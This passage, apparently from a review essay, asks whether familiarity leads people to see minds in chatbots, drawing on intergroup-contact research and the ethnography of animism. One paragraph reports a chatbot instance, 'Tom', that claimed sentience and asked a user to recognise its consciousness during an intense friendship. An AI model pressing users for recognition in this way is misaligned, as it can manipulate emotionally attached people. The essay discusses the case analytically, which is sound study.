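This is why people can take the intentional stance more as they use a machine, though not with every machine. The owner of the vacuum cleaner soon learns about the battery and the black rug, which give her a simpler and more reliable way to predict it, so she can stop talking about what it wants. The chess player never finds a simpler way to predict her opponent. Neither does someone who uses a chatbot every day, since even a good grasp of how language models work would not let him predict the next reply. Lemaignan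 and colleagues could therefore be right about vacuum cleaners and wrong about chatbots, because by their own reasoning familiarity turns a machine into a tool when it gives the user a simpler way to predict it.

Dennett's critics object that his standard is too easy to meet, since even a thermostat could count as believing that the room is cold. Dennett accepted something close to this, and thought the difference between a thermostat and a person was one of degree. Shevlin calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts because whether they apply depends relatively little on how a thing works inside. A user can therefore sincerely say that a chatbot believes Paris is in France without taking a position on what happens inside it, let alone on whether it can suffer.

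Theriault and Young (2014) argue in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology* that the intentional stance does not account for moral concern. A chess player who attributes plans to a program will still switch it off in the middle of a game. To explain moral concern, Theriault and Young add the phenomenal stance, which Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack proposed in 2006. Taking this stance means regarding something as able to feel, so that things can go well or badly for it.

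Getting better at predicting what others will do does not in itself lead people to think about what others feel. A poker player can become very good at working out what his opponent believes about his cards without considering how she feels about losing. Jack, Robbins and Andreas Roepstorff claim that people have a specialized system for thinking about felt states. If so, practice at predicting a chatbot would train a different system. After a thousand hours of help with spreadsheets, a user could have a detailed picture of the program's "goals" and be no more concerned for it.

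The separation is probably less clean than this suggests, because attributing emotions also helps people predict behavior. Someone handling a strange dog wants to know whether it is frightened. If a chatbot's replies reliably became curt after an insult, a user might find that assuming it was upset was the best way to predict its next reply. The user would then have attributed an emotion to the chatbot for purely practical reasons, and might start to feel sorry for it.

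Researchers have also questioned whether the phenomenal stance describes ordinary people. Sytsma and Machery point out that philosophers often assume their notion of felt experience comes from common sense, though nobody had adequately tested this. In *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, Wyrwa (2025) goes further, arguing that research suggests people have no such everyday concept. He adds that supporters of the stance conflate felt experience with emotion, although seeing a colour is conscious and need not be emotional. Attributing some conscious states to someone even made people see them less as a being that others can wrong. Wyrwa instead proposes an "affective stance", in which people's concern for others depends on the emotions and moods they attribute to them.

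The argument about familiarity still mostly holds after this correction, since practice at predicting something doesn't necessarily teach people about its moods any more than about its felt experience in general. But the correction matters for measurement, because researchers who ask people whether a chatbot is "conscious" could miss the change that affects how people treat it, which may be a new belief that it gets sad.

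### Evidence about a mind or a relationship with one

In all of these theories, contact changes the observer's opinion of the thing observed. The simplest version, which might be called the evidential view, is that whether something can feel is a fact about it, and contact gives people more evidence of that fact. An owner who sees her dog limp, refuse its food and flinch when she touches its leg is better placed than a passer-by to say that it is in pain.

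On this view, more contact helps only if it brings new evidence. Another month with a chatbot mostly brings more text. Developers trained the chatbot on people's writing, including writing about their feelings, so it could produce moving remarks about loneliness whether or not it felt anything. After the first few such remarks, more of them add little evidence.

Other philosophers think this gets things the wrong way round. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that his attitude towards another person is "an attitude towards a soul", and denied that he was *of the opinion* that the other has a soul. When a woman puts an arm round a friend who has burst into tears, her certainty that the friend has feelings is part of her response, rather than a conclusion she reached beforehand. Wittgenstein was writing about people, but two philosophers of technology have developed related ideas for machines. Mark Coeckelbergh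 argues that a thing's moral standing grows out of the relations in which people live with it, rather than being a property they detect inside it. David Gunkel argues that people respond to something first and settle what it is afterwards, although they suppose that they must find out what it is before deciding how to treat it.

Shevlin mentions a case that supporters of either view could cite. Rob Burley, a television producer, wrote in the Times about his intense friendship with "Tom", an instance of the chatbot Claude that claimed to be sentient and asked him to recognize its consciousness. On the evidential view, Tom's claim is weak testimony, for the reason just given. A relational philosopher would be more interested in the friendship, in which Tom had become someone who could ask Burley for something. We can't use the case to tell which view is right, because Tom's claims and the friendship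 occurred together.

Opponents of the relational account object that it fails to protect those whom nobody befriends. A prisoner whom no one visits has hardly any relationships, yet his guards wrong him if they beat him. The account could also give a charming robot moral standing because people enjoy its company. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can reply that tests of inner properties have a poor record, since powerful people chose the properties and decided who passed. That is a good reason to distrust the people who set the tests, but the prisoner's pain matters whether or not anyone has a relationship with him. The account is more convincing as a description of how people come to treat something as a person than as a guide to when they are right to do so. Ethnographers describe societies in which personhood depends on relationships in much this way.

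The evidential view has a difficulty too, since hardly anyone seems to weigh evidence about whether their friends can feel. Its defenders can reply that the belief may be so well supported that nobody bothers to check it. People do check when the case is unclear. For example, relatives of someone who is unresponsive after an accident watch for eye movements.

The two views predict different reactions when the evidence changes but the relationship doesn't. A woman might talk to a chatbot for two years and then learn that its developers scripted the remarks that moved her most. If she had been treating those remarks as evidence, she should now be less sure that it feels anything and less inclined to think she owes it something. If her attitude came from the relationship, she may accept the news and still feel that it would be wrong to delete the chatbot without saying goodbye. Her reaction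 could also be a mix of the two.

### Predictions over time

Only Lemaignan and colleagues give specific times in their theory, and they count anything longer than about a week as long-term. The other rows are inferences from the arguments above. Except where a change is noted, they apply to a machine that stays the same.

| Theory | What it mainly concerns | After one meeting | After several weeks | After years |
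|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-factor theory, through knowledge and prediction | Human-like qualities | High if the thing is strange and hard to predict | Lower, as people learn what it does | Low, unless it remains unpredictable |
| Three-factor theory, through the need for company | Human-like qualities, perhaps especially feelings | Higher in lonely people | Higher still if a bond forms | High while the bond keeps the need alive, lower if the need fades |
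| Three-phase model of Lemaignan and colleagues | Observable reactions | At or near the peak | Settled below the peak, possibly at zero | The same level, with brief rises after unexpected behaviour |
| Surprise, as De Santis and Rizzi describe it | The impression of a mind | High if the replies astonish the user | Lower, as the replies become familiar | Low, with a new peak after each striking improvement |
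| Signals, as Macrine describes them | Momentary reactions | As high as the signals make it | Unchanged | Unchanged unless the signals change |
| Intentional stance | Beliefs, goals and plans | Some attribution | More for a chatbot, less for a simple machine | Habitual for a chatbot, rare for a simple machine |
| Phenomenal stance | Felt experience and moral concern | Depends on cues of feeling | No change from practice at prediction | No change from practice at prediction |
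| Relational view | Moral standing | Little standing | Some, if a relationship develops | Possibly a great deal, with or without a belief that it feels |
| Evidential view | Belief about felt experience | A guess from limited evidence | Up or down, depending on what people learn | Little further change once contact brings nothing new |

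## Trials and panel studies of contact between human groups

Researchers have studied contact between human groups for about seventy years, and they don't first have to settle whether members of the other group have minds. But most of this research measures prejudice, meaning how negatively people feel about a group. Someone can come to like a group better without seeing more mind in its members, so a fall in prejudice answers only part of the question. A much smaller set of studies measures how human the other group seems to participants.

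### The contact hypothesis

In 1954 the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice, provided the circumstances are right. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, lists the four conditions as Allport's student Thomas Pettigrew later stated them:

- the groups have equal status within the situation, whatever their status outside it;
- authorities, law or custom support the contact;
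- the groups have a common goal;
- they cooperate to reach it.

A football team with players from two hostile villages could meet all four of Allport's conditions. The players have equal status on the pitch, the league supports mixed teams, and everyone wants to win, which requires them to cooperate. A landlord who collects rent from his tenants in person every month meets at most the condition of institutional support, because the law permits his visits.

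Pettigrew described several ways such contact might work: people learn that some of their beliefs about the group were false, adjust their attitudes to match their own friendly behavior, make friends in the group, and rethink what their own group considers normal. The review *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction* (2022) adds that people become less anxious about meeting the group and more able to empathize with it. Only some of these changes require people to consider what members of the other group think or feel. For example, a man who learns that the immigrants on his street pay their taxes has lost a false belief about their conduct, but he may still never have wondered what they feel.

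### Contact and dehumanization

The largest collection of evidence on contact and perceived humanity is *Intergroup Contact Reduces Dehumanization and Meta-Dehumanization* (Bruneau, Hameiri and colleagues, 2021), which covers about 7,700 people in 16 samples from five countries. The researchers measured blatant dehumanization, the open kind that the "Ascent of Man" slider records, and meta-dehumanization, the belief that the other group sees one's own group as less than human. This belief is often justified, because people who rate another group as closer to apes can expect the same treatment in return (Borinca, 2023, *Dehumanization of outgroup members*).

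Twelve of the samples were surveys, covering 5,388 participants and eight target groups. Bruneau and colleagues combined the results and found that people who reported better contact with a group dehumanized it less and were less inclined to think that it dehumanized them. This pattern was consistent across countries, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one conflict. But a survey that questions people once can't show whether the contact or the attitude came first. A woman who already thinks of Muslims as no less human than herself is more likely to accept a Muslim colleague's invitation to lunch, and more likely to enjoy it.

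The quality of contact may matter more than the number of meetings because people can meet routinely without thinking about what the other person wants, as when a commuter passes the same homeless man every morning. Pleasant contact also makes people less afraid, and fear makes it hard to take an interest in someone's feelings. The number of meetings may still matter when the contact is good. Capozza and colleagues describe a survey of Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland by Tam and colleagues, in which people with a higher score for quality multiplied by quantity infrahumanized the other group less.

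Participants rate the quality of contact themselves, though, and someone who despises a group will probably rate the same conversation lower than others would. Self-reported quality therefore partly measures the attitude that researchers want it to explain. A count of meetings has less of this problem.

For their second design, Bruneau and colleagues used a panel, questioning the same people more than once. Among 1,103 Americans, those who reported better contact with Muslims at the start dehumanized Muslims less six months later, and were less inclined to think that Muslims dehumanized them. The time order is an improvement because the later views cannot have caused the earlier contact, but some lasting trait could still have produced both.

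In the third design, which came closest to an intervention, American students met Muslim students online over a semester. Among the 487 Americans, this contact was associated with less dehumanization of Muslims and a weaker belief that Muslims dehumanized them. The researchers call this part quasi-experimental because they did not assign students to the contact at random. Students who join such a programme may already be willing to change their minds, and a semester of reading and growing up may change their views even without the contact.

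*Virtual contact improves intergroup relations between non-Muslim American and Muslim students* (Hebel-Sela, Hameiri and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, partly addresses this with two quasi-experiments involving 2,886 participants in total. The Muslim students came from the Middle East, North Africa and Southeast Asia. Participants in the programme dehumanized the other group less than they had before it, and less than a control group did. Their attitudes to the other group also improved. The control group makes it unlikely that news events or the passing of a semester explain the change. But without random assignment, the programme and control groups could still have differed in how open they were to persuasion. And because attitudes and perceived humanity improved together, the students may mostly have come to like each other better.

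### Experiments in both directions

Contact may lead people to see others as more human, or people who see others as more human may seek contact. Capozza and colleagues, who ran the training with Moroccan faces described earlier, ran an experiment to test each possibility.

In the first, 61 Italian psychology students looked at Moroccan faces on a screen while words flashed up for 40 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. Half received words for things that people consider uniquely human, such as "morality", "regret" and "citizen", and the other half received words such as "instinct", "rage" and "cub". They all then moved a small figure, which they imagined to be themselves, towards or away from Moroccan names, and the researchers timed how long they took to start.

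Students in the first group started moving towards the names after 692 milliseconds on average and away from them after 800. In the second group the times were 708 and 742, which was not a statistically significant difference. Capozza and colleagues concluded that seeing a group as human creates a wish for closeness. But they had also predicted that the first group would approach faster than the second, and it did not reliably do so. Most of the difference between the groups came from the first group moving away more slowly, and that was not statistically significant either. Even if the effect is real, a few hundredths of a second at a keyboard is weak evidence of how people would respond to, say, a lunch invitation.

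The second experiment, with 57 students, reversed the direction. Nineteen of them moved the figure towards Moroccan faces 72 times while imagining a positive, cooperative meeting. Another 20 moved it towards pictures of furniture, and the remaining 18 saw the Moroccan faces but only moved the figure sideways. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the uniquely human traits of morality, rationality, reasoning and intellectual ability characterize Moroccans. The averages were 4.74 for the approach group, 4.06 for the sideways group and 3.64 for the furniture group. Ratings of traits that people share with animals, such as impulsiveness, did not differ. The effect on the uniquely human traits remained when the researchers adjusted for how favourably participants rated Moroccans in general.

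These differences are large (0.91 standard deviations between the approach and sideways groups), but averages from groups of about twenty people are unstable. Capozza and colleagues also collected the same ratings from 45 other students who had done no training. Their average was 4.02, close to the sideways group's and well above the furniture group's. There is no obvious reason why pictures of furniture would lower anyone's opinion of Moroccans, so the comparison with the sideways group is the safer guide.

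Nobody in this experiment met a Moroccan, either. The researchers told participants to imagine the meeting going well, and they call the procedure a special form of imagined contact. The experiment shows that people's ratings of a group's humanity can shift quickly after they rehearse friendly approaches. It is unclear how long the shift lasts, whether a real conversation with its awkward moments would produce it, or why it happens. Increased trust in Moroccans statistically explained part of the shift, but the data also fitted a model in which seeing Moroccans as more human increased trust.

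There is still little evidence that seeing an outgroup as more human leads people to have more contact with it. An earlier panel study by Brown and colleagues, summarized by Capozza and colleagues, found that people who met an outgroup often later infrahumanized it less, but those who infrahumanized it less did not go on to meet it more. *Ameliorating War's Shadows* (2025) offers some support for the reverse direction. It reports that people with more disturbing memories of war were more likely to believe the other side dehumanized them, and that people who believed this tended to dehumanize the other side and be less open to meeting it. The association held after the researchers accounted for past contact, but it is still a correlation.

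### The wider record on prejudice

Few trials measure perceived humanity, so the much larger literature on prejudice is the best guide to how strong an effect to expect from contact. Its results have become less encouraging as methods have improved.

For years the standard reference was a 2006 analysis by Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, which pooled 515 studies. According to Lowe, they found that contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). They also found that the benefit extended to the whole outgroup and to groups that had no part in the contact. Studies that met Allport's conditions tended to show larger effects, but contact also helped without them. Many of the 515 studies were not experiments, so people who disliked a group could have avoided contact with it.

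Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, searched hundreds of studies for experiments that had assigned contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day later. They found 27, of which only 11 concerned contact across racial or ethnic lines, the kind courts and policymakers had mostly wanted to know about. In one experiment of the kind they included, white students at a South African university who were randomly assigned Black roommates showed less prejudice on a test of automatic associations.

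The average effect in the 27 experiments was 0.39, close to the older figure. But the less precise studies, which are usually the small ones, reported larger effects, as one would expect if researchers did not publish small studies that found nothing. In the three experiments whose researchers had published an analysis plan beforehand, the average effect was only 0.016.

Lowe searched public registries for experiments that researchers had registered before analysing their outcomes. He found results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries, and counted only the outcomes the researchers had declared in advance as their main ones.

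| Review | Studies | Average reduction in prejudice, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) | 515, many of them not experiments | 0.43 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomized, with outcomes after a day or more | 0.39 |
| Clochard (2024), as Lowe reports it | 44 papers, extending Paluck, Green and Green | 0.22 |
| Clochard's pre-registered studies only | 13 | 0.13 |
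| Lowe, contact alone | 41 pre-registered in total, not all usable for this comparison | 0.08 |
| Lowe, contact combined with something else, such as job training | The same 41, not all usable for this comparison | 0.13 |

If half of a town would accept an immigrant as a neighbour, Lowe's estimate of 0.08 means that 54 per cent would after a typical programme of contact. Pettigrew and Tropp's figure would raise the share to about 71 per cent. Lowe's estimate could be a little high, because he could find no results for 12 other registered experiments that met his criteria, and researchers are more likely to write up an experiment that worked.

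The median length of contact in these experiments was one hour, and half of the programmes introduced participants to only one member of the other group. But contact ranged from a few minutes on a doorstep to more than a thousand hours in Norwegian military training, so brevity may not fully explain the small effects. A lack of Allport's conditions doesn't explain them either, since most programmes met most of the conditions. The in-person programmes that met all four had, if anything, smaller effects than the rest. When researchers randomly varied a condition within one experiment, contact tended to work better with the condition than without it. So the conditions seem to help, but not enough to make the effects large.

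Lowe found that contact changed how people behaved towards those they had met more than it changed their view of the whole group. A player on a mixed team might socialize with his Muslim teammate and still object to a mosque nearby. Pettigrew and Tropp's result is more hopeful about whether attitudes to the whole group improve, but it comes from older, weaker evidence.

### Stable differences that look like an effect of contact

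Experiments of this kind are expensive, so researchers often use panel studies, which test whether people with more contact at one time have warmer attitudes later, after adjusting for their earlier attitudes. This comparison can show an effect of contact where there is none, even though it seems to settle whether contact leads to warmer attitudes or warmer attitudes lead to contact.

Two hypothetical women rate their warmth towards immigrants out of 7 in a spring survey and again in autumn. The first is curious about people, has many immigrant friends, and usually gives a 6. The second prefers what she knows, has no immigrant friends, and usually gives a 4. In spring both answer 5, the first because she has just quarrelled with a colleague and the second because she is in a good mood. By autumn they are back to 6 and 4. A researcher comparing their answers might wrongly conclude that having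 immigrant friends made the first woman warmer and having none made the second colder, when both had only returned to their usual attitudes.

Psychologists have identified several traits that could play this role. One is right-wing authoritarianism, a lasting preference for obedience and convention. People high in it tend both to avoid outgroups and to dislike them. Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues, in *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact* (2026), checked how much of the published evidence could be due to differences in such traits. They obtained 31 datasets from 21 publications, with 33,348 participants, and analysed each dataset in three ways.

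The traditional analysis, called the cross-lagged panel model, makes the comparison that went wrong with the two women. A second version also uses answers from earlier rounds of the survey, which give a better idea of what is normal for each person. The third, the random-intercept model, separates each person's own average from the ups and downs around it, so researchers can test whether someone who has more contact than is usual for her later has a warmer attitude than is usual for her. Both newer versions need at least three rounds of questions.

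With the traditional model, about half of the estimated effects supported the contact hypothesis, and the average effect was small but reliable (0.05, on a scale like that of a correlation). The average was 0.02 with the second model and 0.01 with the third, and neither was reliably different from zero. Friehs and colleagues also found a substantial correlation, about 0.31, between people's average contact and their average attitude. People who generally have more contact therefore tend to have warmer attitudes, but the panels provide little evidence that an increase in a person's contact makes their attitude warmer later.

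Contact may still have effects that these panel studies missed. Only about a quarter of the datasets were large enough to detect effects of the usual size. Most participants had lived alongside the outgroup for a long time, and Friehs and colleagues suspect that first meetings and sudden changes, such as starting university, matter more than a month of slightly more contact with the same acquaintances. If a childhood friendship permanently changed how a man sees immigrants, the random-intercept model would treat that change as part of his average, not as an effect of contact. Lowe's experiments also found small positive effects, which stable traits cannot explain because participants were randomly assigned to contact.

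The re-analysis undermines any panel study that relies on the traditional comparison. Friehs and colleagues measured attitudes such as warmth, trust and anxiety rather than dehumanization, but the finding that good contact with Muslims predicts less dehumanization six months later is open to the same objection. A curious, trusting person would probably report better contact in the first survey and less dehumanization in the second, even if the contact had not changed her views.

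### Unpleasant contact and contact under domination

Contact can also worsen attitudes. A tenant whose neighbour shouts at him through the wall becomes more familiar with the neighbour and has more reason to dislike him each week. Friehs and colleagues mention earlier research in which negative contact affected attitudes especially strongly, but in their own data positive and negative contact looked about equally important. People with more negative contact had worse attitudes on average (a correlation of about −0.33), but again the stricter models did not show that negative contact caused attitudes to change.

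Positive contact may have the advantage of being more common. Bond, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution*, surveyed 1,014 White and Black residents of the United Kingdom and followed 1,030 Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. Positive face-to-face contact was more frequent than negative, online or second-hand contact, and more closely related to prejudice. A measure that adds up all encounters will mix experiences that have opposite effects.

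Domestic slavery suggests that knowing people well is not enough to make someone see them as equals. Enslaved women in the American South cooked for the families that owned them, nursed their children and often slept under the same roof. An owner could know such a woman for forty years, including her voice, her illnesses and her sense of humour, and still sell her son. On Allport's theory, this kind of contact had little chance of making the women equals in their owners' eyes, because the law made them unequal, the owners forced them to cooperate, and the two sides had opposing goals on the matters that counted most.

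Slave owners' own words suggest that they saw minds in the people they enslaved. When people escaped, owners placed newspaper advertisements describing the fugitives' skills, how they spoke and where they had probably gone, often to a husband or wife on another plantation. Owners who wrote these notices took it for granted that the people who had escaped made plans and loved others. Owners who threatened to sell a child also relied on the parent's love for that child.

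Two earlier findings suggest how this could have worked. People who want to predict someone attend more to plans than to feelings, and in Rai and colleagues' experiments, people who imagined hurting a stranger for money went on to see less mind in him. An owner had good reason to notice what an enslaved woman knew and intended, and a strong motive to discount how much she suffered. Nobody measured this at the time, so this account of what owners thought is only a guess. We also can't compare them with owners who rarely met the people they enslaved and may have seen even less mind in them. Still, the history shows that decades of close acquaintance do not reliably lead people to grant someone moral standing.

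The psychologist Nils Karl Reimer discusses the hypothesis that contact with a more powerful group can weaken disadvantaged people's support for changing the system. If so, kindness between a mistress and her servant could make life in the house more pleasant while helping to preserve their unequal relationship.

### What could carry over to animals and machines

The warning about stable differences also applies to non-humans. Someone who already suspects that chatbots have feelings may spend more evenings talking to one, and someone who loves animals is more likely to get a dog. If heavy chatbot users see more mind in chatbots, that could reflect the sort of people who become heavy users. The quality of the contact may also matter, since an hour of confiding in a chatbot gives a person different things to think about from an hour of correcting its spreadsheets.

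Weak generalization is likely to carry over to animals and machines too. A woman may become convinced that her own dog is grieving and still eat pork that evening. With a chatbot, the wider group is itself unclear. It could be every other conversation with the same program, chatbots in general, or machines of any kind. A user who grows fond of one named companion may not extend that fondness to any of them.

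Friehs and colleagues suggest that first meetings change people most. This might also be true of first meetings with machines, but it is harder to test, because a large change in the first weeks with a robot might be a novelty effect. Researchers would have to keep measuring long after the novelty had worn off.

Allport's conditions are harder to apply to animals and machines. The support of authorities has a counterpart, because companies, churches and parents can all encourage people to take a machine's feelings seriously or tell them not to. Equal status is usually missing, since a dog depends on its owner for food and a chatbot takes instructions from a user who can delete the conversation. Ordinary use therefore resembles contact between a master and a servant more than contact between teammates, and the theory leads us to expect the least from that kind of contact. The chatbot is still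 not comparable to an enslaved person, who was a human being and undoubtedly could suffer.

A programmer and a coding assistant can work on the same bug, but people disagree about whether the assistant wants to fix it, and so about whether the two have a common goal. The psychological effect of contact may not depend on this. In Capozza and colleagues' second experiment, participants only imagined cooperating with a face on a screen. Lowe also found that online contact had larger effects than contact in person, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If imagined cooperation is enough, working with a machine that has no goals could still affect a user. But Capozza and colleagues' participants already knew that Moroccans have minds, and the people in Lowe's online experiments were dealing with other humans.

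The main obstacle to applying these findings to chatbots is that contact between human groups seems to help largely by reducing anxiety and hostility, which few people feel towards a chatbot. Someone who loses his hostility towards a human outgroup can rely on what he already knew, that its members are people. A chatbot user has no such knowledge, so familiarity would have to give him a new belief that the chatbot can feel.

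## Ethnography of people who treat animals, plants and objects as persons

Ethnography is the study of a way of life by sharing it for months or years. Trials of contact usually last hours or months, and researchers cannot randomly assign children to families that treat animals as persons, but an anthropologist can live with such a family. Anthropologists record what people say about animals, plants and objects, and how they act towards them, for example when a bear charges. Ethnography has no control group, and much of it depends on one researcher and a few people who were willing to talk. It is therefore good evidence that people treat non-humans as persons, and of what this involves, but weaker evidence of why they do.

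### Stones that are alive and stones that are not

The American anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell worked in the 1930s among the Ojibwa of the Berens River in Canada, according to *A. Irving Hallowell's research on the Ojibwe animism*. Ojibwa grammar divides nouns into two classes, which Europeans labelled "animate" and "inanimate". The animate class includes people and animals, but also the sun, thunder, kettles, pipes and stones. In *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View*, Hallowell (1960) recalls asking an old man whether all the stones around them were alive, and the man answering after long thought, "No! But some are."

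The same man had told Hallowell about a ceremony his father once led. His father walked around the path inside the tent, returned to his place and began to sing, and a big round stone rolled along the path he had taken. The man said he had seen this several times and that others had seen it too. Hallowell's friend Chief Berens owned a boulder with contours like eyes and a mouth. According to the story, the mouth opened when the chief's great-grandfather tapped the boulder with a new knife, and he took out a small sack of medicine, but the boulder no longer did such things.

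Hallowell concluded that the Ojibwa, like his readers, do not see stones in general as alive. But the Ojibwa allow in advance that a stone might move by itself, and then rely on what people have seen particular stones do. A geologist who saw a stone roll uphill would look for something pulling it, such as a wire.

In one story Hallowell reports about the Ojibwa, a stone followed the leader of a ceremony. The people there thought the leader's power had moved the stone, not that it had chosen to follow him, so even a moving stone was not necessarily a person. In another story, a white trader dug up a large stone in his potato patch and sent for John Duck, who led ceremonies in a pavilion nearby, because the trader assumed the stone belonged there. Duck bent down and quietly asked the stone whether it had ever been in his pavilion. According to Duck, it said no. Hallowell says that Duck treated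 the stone as if it were a person, but he does not infer that the Ojibwa think of such stones as persons. He heard these stories from other people and saw none of the stones do anything himself.

Hallowell called the sun, the winds and the great Thunder Birds of Ojibwa stories "other-than-human persons". They need not look human, and many can change their shape. They understand speech, make choices and have dealings with people. The Ojibwa call both them and old men "grandfathers", and either kind of grandfather can give a blessing and impose a rule in return. These are mostly signs of what Gray and colleagues call agency. Hallowell's examples have much less to do with whether a stone or a wind can suffer.

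### Persons made by sharing

Bird-David (1999), in *“Animism” Revisited*, thought Hallowell had left out how people come to hold such views and why they keep them. She had lived in 1978 and 1979 with the Nayaka, hunter-gatherers in the Nilgiri hills of South India. Fewer than 70 Nayaka lived in the area, at five sites where families ate and slept a few metres apart. They expected one another to share with whoever was present, and they counted anyone they kept sharing with as kin, including Bird-David.

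Bird-David argues that the Nayaka make non-human relatives in the same way. They use the word *devaru* for beings she calls "superpersons", and which beings count depends on what has happened between them and people. A woman named Devi pointed to a stone standing among the huts and said it had come towards her while she was digging for roots. Another stone had jumped into a woman's lap as she rested under a tree. The women brought these two stones home to live with them, but regarded the many others nearby as ordinary stones.

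People called some elephants devaru but not others. One man said that an elephant that walked harmlessly between the houses at night was devaru, and another said the same of one that looked straight into his eyes. But when a man named Kungan heard a lone and dangerous elephant in the forest, he avoided it and called it simply an elephant.

On Bird-David's account, contact causes people to see a thing as a person. They deal with it socially, it seems to respond, and it becomes a person to them in the process, without their first deciding that it is one. Relational philosophers make a similar claim, but Bird-David is describing what a particular community does.

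The stories about stones and elephants each describe a single surprising event, such as a stone jumping into someone's lap, so they are weaker evidence for the role of familiarity than they seem. The anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, commenting on the article, thought her account resembled the old idea that people see a spirit in anything out of the ordinary. If such surprises make devaru, the cause is closer to novelty than to familiarity.

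Bird-David's better evidence for familiarity comes from a gathering that each Nayaka settlement holds about once a year. For two days and the night between, men go in and out of trance and speak as various devaru. The others joke and bargain with the devaru, ask them for cures, and hear them complain that the food is worse than last year's. The conversation must not stop, so when it flagged, somebody would grudgingly go over and chat. People recognize each devaru by its manner, and the more years it has appeared, the more vividly they know it. Bird-David thinks these conversations train people to notice how a stone or an animal responds to them when they are back in the forest.

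This looks like an effect of familiarity built up over time, but a human performer supplies the voice, the jokes and the complaints. The Nayaka are getting to know a character played by a neighbour, and it would be surprising if that character did not seem to have a mind. We can't tell from this how much personhood a hill would acquire if nobody ever spoke for it.

Later work with the Nayaka suggests that the purpose of contact matters as well as the amount. Some Nayaka had taken up farming and begun to keep animals. *How persons become things* reports that they treated the same animals and plants as sentient companions on some occasions and as objects on others, depending on who approached the animal or plant, when, and why. They did this in the forest as well as on the farm. This fits the earlier finding by Rai and colleagues that people see less mind in someone after imagining hurting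 that person for money, although the Nayaka were not in an experiment and their lives were also changing in other ways.

### Hunters who grant animals a point of view

In his 1998 article *Cosmological Deixis and Amerindian Perspectivism*, Viveiros de Castro describes a view, widespread among peoples of the Amazon, that animals see themselves as persons. In this view, which he calls perspectivism, jaguars literally see blood as manioc beer, and vultures see the maggots in rotting meat as grilled fish. Animals also see their fur or feathers as ornaments, and they have chiefs and ceremonies.

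As Harvey (2017) explains in *If Not all Stones Are Alive…*, perspectivism is the view that all creatures share one culture but live in different worlds because their bodies differ. A jaguar and a man both drink beer, but what counts as beer depends on the drinker's body. Someone brought up in Europe, by contrast, tends to think that all creatures live in one physical world and that only people have culture.

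A hunter could hardly get the idea that jaguars see blood as beer from watching them, even for thirty years. People learn it from stories and from shamans, who claim to be able to take an animal's point of view and come back. Long contact with jaguars may add details, such as how a jaguar stalks. Critics such as Alcida Ramos object that the theory, known as perspectivism, fits many different Amazonian peoples into one scheme.

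Taking an animal's point of view can help a hunter kill it. The Danish anthropologist Rane Willerslev hunted with the Yukaghir of north-eastern Siberia, and in his 2007 book *Soul Hunters* he describes an old man, Spiridon, stalking an elk. Spiridon wore an elk-hide coat, hair side out, and had covered his skis with skin from an elk's legs to make them sound like an elk moving through snow. He rocked from side to side as he moved. A female elk with her calf saw him and eventually came towards him, and he shot them both.

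He told Willerslev afterwards that he had seen two persons dancing towards him. The mother was a beautiful young woman who sang and invited him to come home with her. He said he would have died if he had gone, so he killed them.

In Spiridon's account, the elk had a home and intentions, and she was trying to do to him what he was doing to her. He did not see this as a reason to spare her. He had to enter her way of seeing far enough to make her trust him, but stop before he lost himself in it. Ojibwa hunters who found a bear in its den in spring spoke to it, asked it to come out so that they could kill it, and apologized.

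Seeing a mind in an animal changes what the hunter owes it but does not by itself protect it. Harvey says that the Ojibwa expect people to behave respectfully even when they are trying to take another's life, and that people do not always manage it. Respect does not necessarily limit how many animals people kill, either. Robert Brightman, who worked with the Rock Cree of Manitoba, argued that their ancestors thought animals would return in new bodies if hunters treated the remains properly, which gave them little reason to limit their kills. The belief that animals were willing partners made it easier to kill many of them.

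### Learning to feel an unseen presence

The American anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann studied how people build a relationship with a God they cannot see. She spent several years with evangelical Christians in Vineyard churches in Chicago and California, who expect God to talk back to them. Newcomers often complained that they heard nothing. Other members taught them to notice thoughts that seemed too sudden or too wise to be their own, and to practise being with God in ordinary ways, which for some meant pouring him a cup of coffee and sitting down to talk.

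Luhrmann noticed that people who prayed a lot in this way tended to describe God more vividly. But people with vivid imaginations might also enjoy praying more, so she and her colleagues ran a trial. They randomly assigned more than a hundred Christians to different exercises for half an hour a day, six days a week, for four weeks. One group listened to recordings of Bible passages with prompts to imagine the scene with all their senses and speak with God inside it. Another group listened to lectures about the Gospels.

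By the end, people in the prayer group reported sharper mental images than those who had heard the lectures. They also reported more unusual sensory experiences, such as hearing a voice when nobody was there, and more intense spiritual experiences.

Both groups had spent about twelve hours with the same religious subject matter, so information about God is unlikely to explain the difference. The groups attended to the material differently, and practising a conversation with God had different results from reading about him, even though any reply came through the person's own mind. This is the closest the anthropological work comes to a proper test of whether repeated dealings with a being make it feel present.

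A relevant weakness of the trial is that everyone in it was already a Christian and had learned to think of God as someone to talk to. Practice made God's presence more vivid to them, but it might do nothing for an atheist, or might give her vivid images that she would attribute to her imagination. Much of the evidence was also self-reported, and people who had spent a month trying to meet God could probably guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

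### Whether contact or teaching comes first

Danny Naveh and Bird-David make the strongest claim about the effect of contact. According to *New Animism*, they hold that animism is absent from the West because people there don't engage directly with plants, animals and other natural things in everyday life. If this were the main cause, people should see whatever they deal with most as persons.

People often do not treat the objects they know well as persons. A Yukaghir hunter depends on his skis all winter and knows them as well as he knows any elk, but The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology notes that the Yukaghir do not treat skis, stones or food as they treat beings that are people. It contrasts them with modern shamans in Swedish cities, who relate to everything as a living person filled with Spirit. The Swedes presumably spend much less time in the forest, but they have learned a doctrine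 that covers everything, including objects such as skis that the doctrine learned by the Yukaghir leaves out.

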